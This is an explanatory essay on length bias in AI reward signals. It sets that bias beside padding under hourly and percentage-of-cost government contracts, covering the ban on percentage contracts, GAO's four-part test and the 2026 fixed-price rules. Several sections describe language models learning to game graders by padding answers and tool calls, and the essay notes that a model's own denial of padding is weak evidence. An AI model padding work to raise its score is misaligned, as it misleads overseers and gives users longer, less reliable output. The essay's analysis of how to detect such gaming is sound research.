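# Length Bias in AI Reward Signals and Padding Under Time-and-Materials Contracts

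## Pay for effort and pay for results in contracts and in AI training

Length bias is a scoring system's tendency to score a longer answer higher when its content is no better. It matters when training language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, because training pushes a model toward whatever scores well. Buyers of professional services have an older version of the same problem. A consultant who bills by the hour earns more by taking longer, and a buyer who cannot watch the work may pay for hours that added nothing. Padding is extra work, text or steps that raise the pay or the score without improving the result.

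A retailer might hire a consultant at $150 an hour to report on the market for electric bicycles in Portugal, covering its size and main sellers and recommending whether to enter. If forty hours are enough to do the job well, ten more hours spent on interviews that repeat earlier ones and on a longer appendix earn the consultant another $1,500. The retailer might instead give the task to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and run programs, whose developer trained it with a grader that rewards thoroughness. In training, a draft with three extra background sections and a dozen redundant searches looks more thorough than a plain draft with the same findings, so it gets a higher score and drafts like it become more common.

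*Federal Contracting* (2022), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, warns that contractors who bill by the hour could conceivably work less efficiently to charge more hours, and that the government has no guarantee of a finished product. The warning is about an incentive; the audit set out to learn how often and why agencies use such contracts, not how often contractors pad their hours.

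### What each contract pays for

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) explains that contract types differ in who carries the risk of a cost overrun and in what the contractor can earn by keeping costs down. The definitions of the four types relevant here come mostly from Part 16 of the current Federal Acquisition Regulation (the *FAR Overhaul*), the rulebook for purchases by federal agencies.

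| Contract | What the buyer pays | Who bears an overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | An agreed sum for a defined deliverable, whatever it costs to produce | The contractor |
| Time-and-materials | A fixed rate per hour worked, profit included, plus materials at cost | The buyer up to a ceiling price, the contractor beyond it |
| Cost plus fixed fee | The contractor's allowable costs, plus a fee that does not move with them | The buyer, generally up to the estimated cost |
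| Cost plus a percentage of cost | All costs, plus a profit that is a percentage of them | The buyer, who also pays more profit on the overrun |

Federal law bans the last type. The middle two are lawful, but they expose the buyer to more risk than the table shows. Under a cost-type contract, the contractor owes only a good-faith effort to finish within the estimate, according to GAO's *Cost-Type Contracts* (2020). A time-and-materials contractor does not have to finish within the ceiling price either, so under either type the buyer can reach the limit and still have no report.

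The regulation also describes a contract much like the retailer's commission. Under a firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort term contract, the buyer pays a fixed amount for a stated quantity of work on a study. The product is usually a report, but payment depends on the effort and not on what the study finds, so a contract called "fixed price" does not necessarily pay for a result. The *FAR Overhaul* allows this form only when the agency has reasonable assurance that less effort could not achieve the intended result. In effect, the agency has to rule out padding before it signs.

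### How a score trains a language model

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same task. A program, a person or another model gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward signal. An update rule then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. This process repeats over many tasks. The update rule doesn't take into account why an answer scored well, so if longer answers tend to score higher, training reinforces whatever produced the extra length, along with any other traits the high-scoring answers shared.

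For some tasks, the reward can come from checking the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward that depends only on this check is called an outcome reward. A market report has no such test, so developers rely on opinion, which they turn into a score in two main ways.

One is a reward model. People, or other models, read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a separate model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual form, the predicted probability that a reader prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between their two scores:

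P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If hurried readers picked the longer report somewhat more often than its content justified, a reward model that fits their choices well will also score longer reports somewhat higher than their content justifies, even though nobody decided that length should count.

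The other way to score an answer is to have a judge, either a language model or a person, grade it directly, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For the bicycle report, the rubric might give three points for a market size with a source, three for naming the five largest sellers and four for discussing the risks in depth. The words "in depth" encourage more text. Criteria that look harmless can also favour volume. A report that mentions thirty companies is more likely to include the right five than one that names only five, so it tends to score higher if the rubric has no penalty for the other twenty-five.

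An agent can be graded on its trajectory as well as the text it writes. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's steps on a task, including its reasoning and its tool calls, which are uses of outside programs such as a search engine or a code runner. A judge that reads the trajectory and gives credit for "wide research" may give more credit for forty searches than for eight, even if the extra thirty-two found nothing.

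Treating such a score as a kind of contract is an established idea. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits it to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), who attributed reward gaming to the gaps that any contract leaves. The paper describes their framework as mostly conceptual.

### One formula for both

The following formula covers the consultant's invoice and the agent's score alike:

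**pay = f + b × effort + c × result**

Here f is a fixed amount, b is the pay added by each extra unit of effort, and c is the pay added by each extra unit of result. Effort can mean hours, words, tokens or tool calls. Each unit of effort also costs the worker k. Economists include such a cost in their concept of moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), following the economist Bengt Holmström, defines moral hazard as arising when an action costs the worker something and others can observe it only imperfectly.

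Padding leaves the result unchanged, so one more unit of it adds b to the pay, takes k from the worker and does nothing to the last term. The worker gains b − k. **Padding pays when b is greater than k.**

Suppose that an hour of work costs the consultant $100 in wages and overheads, and that all four contracts pay $6,000 for the forty hours the report needs. The consultant then makes a profit of $2,000 under each contract. If the consultant adds ten hours of padding, the profit depends on the contract.

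| Contract | b, per hour | Profit at 40 hours | Profit at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $6,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost plus a fixed fee of $2,000 | $100 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Time-and-materials at $150 an hour | $150 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost plus 50% of cost | $150 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Under the fixed price, each padded hour costs the consultant $100. Under cost plus fixed fee, b equals k, so the consultant has no reason to pad or hurry. This fits the phrase "only a minimum incentive to control costs," which the Congressional Research Service quotes from the regulation. Under the other two contracts, the consultant makes $50 of profit on every wasted hour.

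The contracts in the last two rows produce different profits when the cost of an hour changes, even though their rows look identical. If the consultant uses a more expensive analyst, at $120 an hour, for the same forty hours, profit under time-and-materials falls to $1,200 because the rate stays at $150. Under cost plus 50%, it rises to $2,400. Both contracts reward extra hours, but a percentage of cost also rewards every other kind of extra spending.

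Even a very large c would not remove the incentive to pad. If the buyer adds a bonus of $80 for each finding it can verify, an hour that yields one such finding is worth $130 to the consultant (150 + 80 − 100), but a padded hour is still worth $50. The bonus changes behaviour only when hours are scarce and the consultant has to choose between the two kinds of hour.

Scarcity of that sort is where a larger body of theory begins. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a bonus on one task draws effort away from another that is hard to measure, so that it may be best to avoid strong incentives altogether, as VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* recounts. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the model over to AI. They assume a fixed budget of effort, a grader that covers only some dimensions of quality, and a number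 λ between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the grader, as opposed to the buyer's real aim, drives behaviour. Where the buyer values a dimension at w and the grader rewards it at r, they define a distortion index:

D = λ × (r / w) + (1 − λ)

For a dimension that the grader does not cover, the index is 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, a criterion worth 0.1 to the buyer that earns 0.3 from the grader has an index of 2, while an unchecked dimension, such as the accuracy of the market figures, has an index of 0.5. More effort goes to the dimension with the highest index, and less to the one with the lowest, than the buyer would choose.

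Wang and Huang offer length gaming as an example, but it doesn't fit their model well. The model requires every dimension to have some positive worth, while padding by definition has none, and the index is undefined at w = 0. The model is more useful for explaining a second harm, which the simple formula leaves out. If the effort budget is fixed, writing extra background sections leaves less effort for checking the figures, so the buyer gets a longer, less reliable report.

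### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is in k. A contractor always has to spend money on wages or give up free time to do extra work, and this alone rules out padding when b is low. When a model is trained, the developer pays for the computing, and that expense doesn't affect the update unless the developer writes it into the reward. Otherwise k is zero, and any b above zero is enough to encourage padding.

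Even a small b can affect training. Suppose a judge gives the bicycle report 7 points for its findings and inadvertently adds 0.02 points for every hundred words. A draft of 1,500 words scores 7.3, and one of 2,500 words with the same findings scores 7.5. Many training methods compare each draft with others on the same task, and some divide the difference by the spread of scores within the group. After that division, training on a pair of drafts favors the higher-scoring one just as strongly when the scores are 7.3 and 7.5 as when they are 3 and 9. Random error in the judge's scores will hide the effect of length in any single comparison, but the effect remains over many comparisons because the errors tend to cancel.

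Padding still has limits, because developers cap the length of an answer and a long draft has more room for mistakes, which lowers the result term. The developer can also supply the missing cost as a length penalty. With a penalty of 0.03 points per hundred words, the shorter draft wins by 6.85 to 6.75. Padding again raises the score only if b exceeds k, but here the developer chooses k.

Writers on the economics of AI sometimes blur this point by treating the model and the company that sells it as one party. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume that an AI agent, like a contractor, wants to maximize the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and they observe that a price per token can then make the agent wordy. They acknowledge that this assumption rests partly on conflating agents with their providers. It does fit the provider, for which b is the price of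 a token and k is the cost of computing it. Their preliminary evidence also concerns a provider. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saw worse results on complex engineering tasks, and the product's creator attributed this to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and the default effort level was medium. Those changes were the developer's decisions about a product, and they point toward too little effort, which is the opposite of padding.

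Contractors and models also differ in what they know. A consultant who bills for repeat interviews knows, or could easily work out, that the report did not need them. Timesheets, audits and penalties all rely on that knowledge. A model can learn to pad without knowing that it is padding. Drafts vary in length by chance, the longer ones score higher, and the training update makes them more probable, much as a breeder gets larger dogs without any dog intending to be large. Wang and Huang's model likewise requires only that the system behave as if it were maximising the score. A capable model might still reason about its grader, but padding does not depend on this, so a model's assurance that it did not pad is very weak evidence.

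Users sometimes need a long answer. The retailer may want every source in an appendix, and a legal opinion should not skip steps. The b in the formula therefore has to mean the reward for length when the result is held constant, which is much harder to observe than the fact that long answers score well.

One experiment, by Saig and colleagues, uses length as a sign of quality. As Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen summarize it, a user wants a provider to answer with the best of three models but cannot see which one it used. Better models wrote long answers, of at least 250 tokens, at different rates from weaker ones, and length costs nothing to check. Under the best contract, the user paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it further. The user compared short answers, at a cost, with a stronger model's reference answer and paid $0.47 for those that came out well. The user did 14% better than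 under the closest simpler contract, which based payment on length alone. But the calculation takes each model's chance of writing a long answer as given. A provider free to add filler could reach 250 tokens with the cheapest model, and a model trained with that payment as its reward would learn to add filler without being told to.

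## Test whether the pay rises with the effort

A worker gains by padding when b, the reward for one more unit of effort, exceeds k, the worker's cost of supplying it. So anyone who sets or judges a score must first find out whether b is above zero, which isn't always clear from the written terms. In American procurement, b is easiest to see in contracts that pay cost plus a percentage of cost. Congress began to outlaw these in 1940, and lawyers have argued ever since about which other arrangements amount to the same thing.

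### How the ban came about

Roser (1984), in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts*, traces the cost-plus-percentage contract to the American building trade of the late nineteenth century, where parties soon went to court over which costs the percentage applied to. In 1894 a New York court let a contractor add 10% to what he paid his subcontractors. In 1917 a New Jersey builder working for cost plus 10% lost a claim for 10% on the cost of financing the building.

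The arrangement spread to government contracts during the First World War. Wages and material prices were changing quickly, and much of what the army and navy wanted, such as aircraft and optical glass, was new to the firms that had to make it. Many firms refused to quote a fixed price, and others quoted one with a huge allowance for surprises. A promise to pay all costs plus a percentage got them started, sometimes before anyone had finished the plans. The percentage meant that a contractor's profit grew with the bill, although defenders of the arrangement argued that a contractor with no worries about profit could concentrate on speed, quality and the lowest practicable cost.

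As early as July 1917, a conference of the War, Navy and Commerce Departments and other bodies concluded that a percentage fee set the contractor's interests against the government's, and that checking the costs would take a lot of work. Congress barred percentage fees from federal housing contracts in 1918. It went no further for two decades, although the financier Bernard Baruch called for a permanent ban in 1931 and, between the world wars, Congress considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits.

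The broader ban came with rearmament, in an act of July 2, 1940 that let the War Department place contracts without advertising for bids, but not on a percentage-of-cost basis. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the Senate had voted to forbid the "cost-plus system" altogether, and negotiators from the two houses narrowed the wording to keep a fixed fee on top of costs legal. Wartime emergency laws repeated the ban. Statutes in 1948 and 1949 made it general, first for the armed services and then for civilian agencies. It is now in 10 U.S.C. 3322(a) and 41 U.S.C. 3905(a), and section 16.101(b) of the *FAR Overhaul* repeats it.

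The ban also covers subcontracts. In 1942 the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, ruled on a builder that worked for the War Department at a fixed fee but had hired another firm at cost plus a percentage. He found that the subcontract defeated the purpose of the ban because the subcontractor's inflated costs would have passed through to the government. The current regulation requires every main contract that is not firm-fixed-price to include a clause forbidding cost-plus-percentage subcontracts. Firm-fixed-price contracts don't need the clause because the main contractor must absorb its subcontractors' costs.

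### What the percentage does, in dollars

A contractor whose fee is 10% of its costs earns $100,000 on a job it can do for $1,000,000. If it spends another $200,000 on things the job does not need, the government reimburses the $200,000 and the fee rises to $120,000. The padding costs the government $220,000 and earns the contractor an extra $20,000. With a fixed fee of $100,000, the same padding would still cost the government $200,000 but would not raise the fee.

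The percentage also discourages thrift, because a contractor that found a way to do the job for $800,000 would lose $20,000 of its fee. The contractor can pad the bill without inventing work or falsifying invoices, by accepting a supplier's first quote or hiring the more expensive of two adequate engineers.

One remedy is to repay costs without paying profit on them. The *FAR Overhaul* bars profit on price adjustments in fixed-price contracts when those adjustments are based on the contractor's actual wages or material costs.

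No one seems to have measured whether the ban lowered what the government paid. Roser's history of the ban does not compare costs before and after it. Roser calls costs in the First World War excessive, but supports this with a trade-journal editorial that predicted high costs and told readers to accept them. A comparison would be hard to make because the laws of 1940 also capped fixed fees at 6% or 7% of estimated cost and changed how the War Department chose its contractors. The case for the ban is based on incentives, and tribunals have enforced the ban on that basis. A military contract appeals board held that a bonus of 2.5% of gross billings for the director of Air Repair, a small company, was illegal, without any evidence that he had inflated a bill.

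### Muschany and the moment of commitment

The leading case on the ban concerned land purchases. In 1940 the War Department wanted about 18,000 acres at Weldon Springs, Missouri, for a munitions plant. It hired R. Newton McDowell to collect options, which are signed offers to sell at a stated price, for a commission of 5% of the price of each parcel. The owners formally paid the commission, but everyone understood that they would add it to their asking price, so the money came from the government. McDowell collected 270 options, and the department accepted all but one. It had completed almost half of the purchases when criticism of the prices led it to repudiate the rest and have the courts take the land at a fair valuation.

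In one of the two cases that reached the Supreme Court, the owners had bought their land for $1,000 in 1939 and improved it since. Their option price was $4,500. The government's witnesses valued the land at $1,972 on average and the owners' witnesses at $4,546. McDowell's commission was $225 at the option price and would have been less than $100 at the government's valuation.

The Eighth Circuit (1943), the federal appeals court that heard the cases, found a violation. Congress had forbidden a "system of contracting", not just a form of contract, so the court looked at how the dealings worked in practice, and they tended to push prices up. For another owner's parcel, McDowell had recommended $4,500 as a fair value, then $10,000, and finally about $4,900 once the government had decided to take the land through the courts. It didn't matter to the court that the percentage went to McDowell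 rather than the seller, since the government paid it either way. No one had to prove that these prices were too high, because a forbidden contract is invalid whatever the price.

The landowners countered that McDowell's commission resembled a fixed fee because it was a known sum by the time the department accepted an option. The Eighth Circuit conceded that this argument had some force but dismissed it as a change of form.

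The Supreme Court accepted it and reversed the decision. Under the contracts that Congress feared, the government first commits itself to pay whatever the work costs, and the contractor then decides how much to spend. At Weldon Springs, each owner offered a definite price, and the department knew exactly what that price and its agent's commission were before it accepted, so neither could change afterward. The Court also relied on the 1940 change of wording. By allowing a fixed fee, Congress had indicated that it did not mind how a contractor calculated its profit, provided the amount was final when the government became bound. A bidder who estimates his costs, adds 10% and offers the total as a fixed price therefore breaks no rule. The Court observed that paying a purchasing agent a share of the purchase price might be unwise but was not illegal for that reason.

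This is a persuasive reading of the statute, but Justice Hugo Black's dissent better describes the incentive, which was that McDowell would make less if the land cost less. The right to refuse an option protects a buyer only if the buyer examines the option. Black noted that the responsible office was handling between 12,000 and 15,000 parcels across 108 projects with about 44 people. The office accepted the $4,500 option four days after McDowell sent it, without doing its own appraisal.

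### The four-part test

GAO turned the Supreme Court's reasoning into a checklist. As GAO's *Marketing Consultants International Limited* (1975) sets it out, the ban applies to an arrangement with these four features:

1. The payment is at a percentage rate set in advance.
2. That rate applies to the actual costs of doing the work.
3. The amount due is uncertain when the parties make the contract.
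4. The amount due rises in step with the costs.

All four have to be present, and the federal appeals court for contract disputes later adopted the same criteria.

The 1975 decision (B-183705) concerned an Army agency that bought computer time through a broker. The broker's fee was a percentage of the seller's bill, and the percentage fell as the bill grew: 13.5% below $25,000, 11% from there to $50,000, 8.5% up to $75,000 and 6% beyond that. The agency could order in two ways. In the first, the broker brought in at least two fixed-price offers and the agency chose one. In the second, the broker chose a seller, had the work done and then billed the agency. GAO held the first method lawful and the second unlawful, although the broker and fee scale were the same. Under the first method, the agency knew the full amount, including the fee, before it committed itself.

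The scale produced an odd effect that might have rescued the second route. Whenever a bill crossed one of the lines, the lower percentage applied to the whole of it, so the fee dropped. GAO gave the example of a bill for $24,900, which earned the broker $3,361.50, while one for $25,000 earned $2,750. The same arithmetic for each line gives these figures:

| Line | Fee on a bill $100 below it | Fee at the line | Bill at which the fee recovers |
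|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $3,361.50 | $2,750 | about $30,560 |
| $50,000 | $5,489 | $4,250 | about $64,580 |
| $75,000 | $6,366.50 | $4,500 | about $106,110 |

Costs and pay therefore did not always rise together. GAO still considered the fourth part of the test met, because the fee grew with the bill overall and a broker who had just crossed a threshold had a reason to run up costs until the loss in pay disappeared.

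That is correct, but it is only half of the incentive. A broker with an $80,000 order earns $4,800. It would earn more by pushing the bill past $106,110, but also by trimming it to $74,900. The dips therefore encourage brokers to cut some bills and inflate others, depending on which amount is easier to reach. GAO did not need to work out which effect was stronger, because the statute bans the payment method whatever its results.

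Agencies have tried other disguises. Roser describes contracts for maintaining aircraft that the United States had given Burma for narcotics control. The monthly management fee was $250 for costs of up to $5,000, and it rose by $500 for each further $5,000 band that costs reached. The agency called these separate fixed fees for different levels of effort, but GAO held that they broke the ban. Extra costs within a band did not raise the fee, but the contractor earned another $500 whenever costs reached the next band.

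Reducing a contractor's profit when it saves money has the same effect as increasing its profit when it spends more. An Air Force contract for a study allowed up to $32,283 for expenses other than labour. If the contractor spent less, the price fell by 108.378% of the difference, so leaving $10,000 unspent would have cut the price by $10,837.80 and the contractor's profit by $837.80. The Air Force's lawyers acknowledged that the clause was a well-meant attempt to avoid overpaying but concluded that it was illegal.

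Some contracts pay for effort in both a lawful and an unlawful way. GAO's *Request for Advance Decision on Cost-Plus-Percentage Contract Provisions* (B-211213) deals with three firms that provided architectural and engineering management to the Department of Labor. They charged a daily rate for each class of employee, with overhead and profit included. They could also add up to 7.5% or 10%, depending on the contract, to the cost of materials, subcontracts, travel and other expenses. At 10%, a firm that bought a $2,000 plane ticket instead of a $400 one would have made $160 more. GAO did not object to the daily rates, but it held the markups void and told the department to recover any overpayment, leaving the firms with the reasonable value of their work.

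The timing of a price can matter as much as its form. Agencies sometimes let a contractor begin under a letter contract, a short authorization that leaves the final terms for later. Roser reports that GAO found a violation where the parties agreed on a supposedly fixed price only when the work was nearly complete, because by then the price could be based on what the contractor had already spent. The courts have been more lenient, and one federal appeals court implicitly accepted a price that the parties negotiated when 90% of the work was done.

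The ban's extension to subcontracts led to an expensive dispute over spare parts for US Navy pilot-training aircraft. Sikorsky Support Services, which held the Navy contracts, bought the parts from Derco Aerospace, another subsidiary of the same parent company. It paid Derco's cost plus 32% and charged the total to the Navy. Derco therefore received a markup of $320 on a part that cost it $1,000 and $480 on one that cost it $1,500. A former Derco employee sued on the government's behalf, and the government took over the case. In 2021 the district court ruled that the markup violated both the statutory ban and the terms of the Navy contracts.

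In *United States of America et al v. Sikorsky Aircraft Corporation et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin found that Sikorsky's cost vouchers were false and that the falsehood was material, but it left the contract damages undecided. The companies agreed in June 2024 to pay $70 million, with no determination of liability, according to *Sikorsky Support Services, Inc. and Derco Aerospace, Inc. Agree to Pay* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin). The ruling is good evidence of how far the ban extends, but not that Derco overpaid its own suppliers, because the markup was unlawful whether or not it did.

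### Why hourly billing escapes

The consultant who charged $150 for an hour that cost $100 made $500 from ten hours of padding, yet time-and-materials contracts are legal. They have two of the four features, since the total is uncertain at the start and rises as the hours accumulate. They lack the other two because the rate is a sum of money rather than a percentage, and it applies to hours worked rather than to what the contractor spent. The contractor can therefore gain from using more labour, but not from using more expensive labour.

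A contract that pays $100 in wages plus 50% of wages for overhead and profit is illegal, because GAO treats even a preset percentage for overhead as a breach of the ban. A contract that pays a flat $150 is legal, even though the buyer's bill is the same as long as wages stay at $100. A percentage elsewhere in an hourly contract also makes it illegal. In 1967, GAO told the Department of Agriculture to cancel a time-and-materials contract that paid the cost of materials plus 15% for overhead and 10% for profit.

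Roser concedes that hourly contracts closely resemble the forbidden ones in their main fault, which is that they give the contractor no incentive to control labour. The government tries to contain this problem with ceiling prices, surveillance and, since April 2026, senior approval for the largest hourly contracts. A contract can therefore pass the four-part test and still pay for padding, which is a serious limitation for anyone applying the test elsewhere.

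### The test applied to a reward

Suppose a developer trains a model with a score equal to the quality of the answer plus 0.001 points per word. An answer with a quality of 7 then scores 7.5 at 500 words and 8 at 1,000. The four parts of GAO's test fit this reward unevenly:

| Part of the test | In the reward | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage set in advance | The developer sets 0.001 before training begins | Partly: the rate is per word, like an hourly rate |
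| Applied to actual costs | The rate applies to words | By analogy only: words cost the policy nothing |
| Amount uncertain at the start | Nobody knows the length until the policy has written the answer | The uncertainty is real, but there is no contract |
| Rises in step with effort | Another 500 words add 0.5 points | Directly |

So this reward most closely resembles hourly billing, which the ban permits. A developer who applied the legal test strictly would approve a formula that pays for every wasted word. The reward is worse than an hourly contract in one respect, because the policy has no expenses to offset the 0.001.

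The third part, a binding commitment, applies only by analogy, because a developer owes the model nothing and can rewrite the formula before the next run. During a run, though, the score takes effect automatically. Nobody reviews a draft and declines to count its 600 needless words, as the War Department could have declined an option. The protection the Supreme Court relied on in *Muschany* is therefore missing unless the developer builds it into the score. A related problem arises if a judge without a fixed scale sees how much work went into an answer before grading it, because the grade can then follow the effort, much as a price set late follows the spending.

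A check of a reward signal should keep only the fourth part and hold the result constant. The tester lengthens an answer without improving it and sees whether the score goes up. The check should cover each component of the score as well as the overall formula, because a formula with no word count in it may still include a mark for thoroughness that rises with length. That mark passes into the total, just as Derco's 32% passed into the Navy's bill.

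A penalty that starts at a threshold complicates the answer. Suppose the developer keeps the 0.001 per word and adds a penalty for answers of more than 1,000 words. The table shows the points that length alone contributes under three versions of the penalty:

| Penalty above 1,000 words | 400 words | 1,000 words | 1,200 words | 2,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 per extra word | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
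| A single deduction of 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.003 per extra word | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

All three penalties leave the incentive to pad unchanged below the threshold. A question that needs 400 words still earns another 0.6 points if the policy pads the answer to 1,000, so a developer who looked only at very long answers would miss most of the padding. Above the threshold, the smallest penalty slows the growth of the score, while the largest makes the score fall as the answer gets longer. The broker's scale had no lasting fall like this, because the fee always recovered eventually. Under the largest penalty, the fourth part of the test is therefore met up to 1,000 words but not beyond.

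The single deduction is the closest match to the broker's scale. The score drops just past the threshold, returns to 1.0 at 1,500 words and keeps rising. GAO's objection applies here too, but a policy gets past the dip differently from a broker. A broker can read the scale and plan a bill large enough to clear the dip, while a policy rewarded only by this score learns from the drafts it has written. If nearly all of its drafts run to about 900 words, the few that stray over the threshold score worse and training discourages them. If some already reach 1,600, they outscore every draft of equal quality below the threshold, and training can move the policy past it. The same formula can therefore limit length in one model and not another, so a test of it has to include answers well beyond the threshold.

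## Choose between a fixed price and payment for time

American law permits hourly contracts even though they reward padding, but it forbids contracts that pay a percentage of cost. Agencies may use hourly contracts only under the conditions in section 16.601 of the *FAR Overhaul*, most of which address ways that paying for effort can go wrong.

### The conditions on an hourly contract

An agency may sign a time-and-materials contract only when it cannot accurately estimate the extent or duration of the work, or predict the costs with reasonable confidence. Contracting officers should also avoid extended use of these contracts once experience gives them a basis for firmer pricing. Similarly, a retailer that has bought three similar market reports should know roughly what a fourth should cost.

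The contracting officer must also sign a written finding that no other type of contract is suitable. If the contract could run for more than three years, the head of the contracting office must approve the finding. An hourly contract is easy to write because nobody has to define the product, and requiring the finding makes it harder to choose one out of convenience. The file must also include an assessment of whether the agency has the resources to manage the contract and a plan for moving toward a fixed price next time.

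The contract also sets a ceiling price, which the contractor exceeds at its own risk. The ceiling limits the buyer's loss but doesn't prevent padding below it. If the retailer sets a ceiling of sixty hours on a job that needs forty, the consultant who charges $150 for an hour that costs $100 can still make $1,000 from twenty wasted hours. A ceiling that rose on request would not protect the buyer, so before raising the ceiling, the officer must analyse the price and record why the increase serves the government. If the change alters the general scope of the contract, the rules on competition also apply.

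The regulation gives a reason for only one of its conditions, surveillance. An hourly contract "provides no positive profit incentive to the contractor for cost control or labor efficiency," so the government must watch the work closely enough to be reasonably sure that the methods are efficient. Checking timesheets is not enough, because they can show that an analyst worked ten hours but not that the task needed ten. The regulation also understates the problem, because a contractor whose hourly rate exceeds its cost profits from inefficiency.

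Some smaller rules prevent other ways of inflating the bill. A firm can charge each hourly rate only for workers with the qualifications for that category of labour, so it cannot charge a senior rate for a junior. Charges for handling materials may include only costs that the hourly rate clearly leaves out. If a contractor won its contract without competition and uses staff from a sister company, the rate generally cannot include a profit for both firms.

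### Fixed price as the default

President Trump made fixed-price contracts the default for federal purchases on April 30, 2026, in Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026). Its rationale is that a contractor has a reason to control costs when the price is fixed, but little reason when its costs are reimbursed. The order cites about $120 billion that agencies committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in fiscal 2024. This figure shows how common these contracts are, but not how much of the money paid for padding.

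The council that writes the regulation revised Part 16 on July 1, 2026, with effect from July 15. An agency head, or a senior official acting for the head, must now approve a written justification for any covered contract worth at least:

- $100 million at the Defense Department
- $35 million at NASA
- $25 million at the Department of Homeland Security
- $10 million at any other agency

The requirement does not apply to research and development, pre-production development of major systems, or contracts that support responses to an emergency, major disaster or contingency operation. Research is the clearest case for an exception because nobody can write a detailed specification for something that hasn't been discovered yet.

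Under the order, contracting officers must justify to the agency head every contract without a fixed price. The regulation is looser, requiring this only for such contracts at or above the thresholds. But it is also stricter, because it covers firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contracts, which buy a set amount of work instead of a result. The order uses Part 16's definition of a fixed price, which includes these contracts, so agencies could have complied with the order by paying a fixed price for hours.

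The new requirement also covers existing contracts that had at least eighteen months left to run on July 15, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026). Agencies have until July 15, 2027 to approve the justifications for these contracts.

When a fixed price does not suit a whole contract, an agency must consider whether it suits part of the contract. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will increasingly split work into separately priced deliverables. The retailer could likewise pay a fixed price for a table of the main electric-bicycle sellers and an hourly rate for interviews, since it cannot predict how many it will need.

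A proposed rule of September 18, 2026 would make the changes permanent. According to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*, it would also let agencies buy metered services, such as cloud computing, as firm-fixed-price purchases. The unit price of a metered service is fixed, but the bill still rises with use, which may do little harm where the buyer controls the use. If agencies applied the same label to an AI agent billed by the token, the seller's software would determine how many tokens were used, and agencies would again be paying for effort under a "fixed price".

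Earlier administrations tried much the same thing as the order, with mixed results according to a separate analysis in the National Law Review. It cites President Obama's 2009 memorandum favouring fixed prices, a Defense Department initiative in 2010 and tighter rules in 2012. GAO found that the share of new cost-reimbursement contracts rose between fiscal 2009 and 2010. For major weapons programs, the Defense Department later increased the money it committed to fixed-price incentive contracts, from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $32 billion in fiscal 2019, but it never formally assessed whether the shift improved cost or schedule. These contracts usually split overruns between the two sides up to a ceiling, so even a good assessment would have been little help in judging whether to replace hourly billing with a firm price. The case for making fixed prices the default therefore rests on the incentive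 they create, much like the case for the percentage-of-cost ban.

### When paying for effort is better

A fixed price can work well when the buyer has settled the requirements, deliverables and acceptance tests. When requirements are still changing, a fixed price does not remove the uncertainty, as Holland & Knight's *Fixed Price, First Choice* (2026) points out. The economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis modeled this problem in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), drawing on the private construction industry. In their model, a fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to cut costs, but every design change forces the parties to renegotiate, which wastes some of the change's value. Reimbursing the builder's costs weakens the incentive to cut them but makes changes easier. Complex projects cost more to specify in full, so the buyer leaves more of the design open, expects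 more changes and prefers to reimburse costs.

Suppose the retailer has agreed to pay $6,000 for its report and then learns of a subsidy for cargo bicycles. A chapter on the subsidy would be worth $2,000 to the retailer and would take the consultant ten hours, which would cost the consultant $1,000. Any price between $1,000 and $2,000 would benefit both sides. But the retailer does not know the consultant's costs and cannot easily bring in a rival halfway through, so the consultant may hold out for $2,300 and lose the extra work. Under an hourly contract, the retailer asks for the chapter, pays $1,500 and gains $500.

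That flexibility has to be worth more than the padding that comes with it. Ten padded hours would cost the retailer $1,500. Hourly billing would then be the better deal only if the retailer needed more than three such changes, all of which would fall through under a fixed price. A market report is unlikely to change that often, but the renovation of an old building might. Bajari and Tadelis analyse contracts that repay costs, but their argument also applies to hourly rates because they too adjust the payment without a new negotiation.

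A fixed price has drawbacks even when nothing changes. National Law Review's *Fixed-Price Contracting as Default* (2026) predicts that contractors will build larger buffers into their prices because they bear the risk of an overrun. A fixed price also tempts them to skimp instead of pad. A consultant who skips ten hours of checking figures raises the profit on a $6,000 report from $2,000 to $3,000, if the retailer still accepts it. The buyer no longer has to watch the hours but has to inspect the product more carefully.

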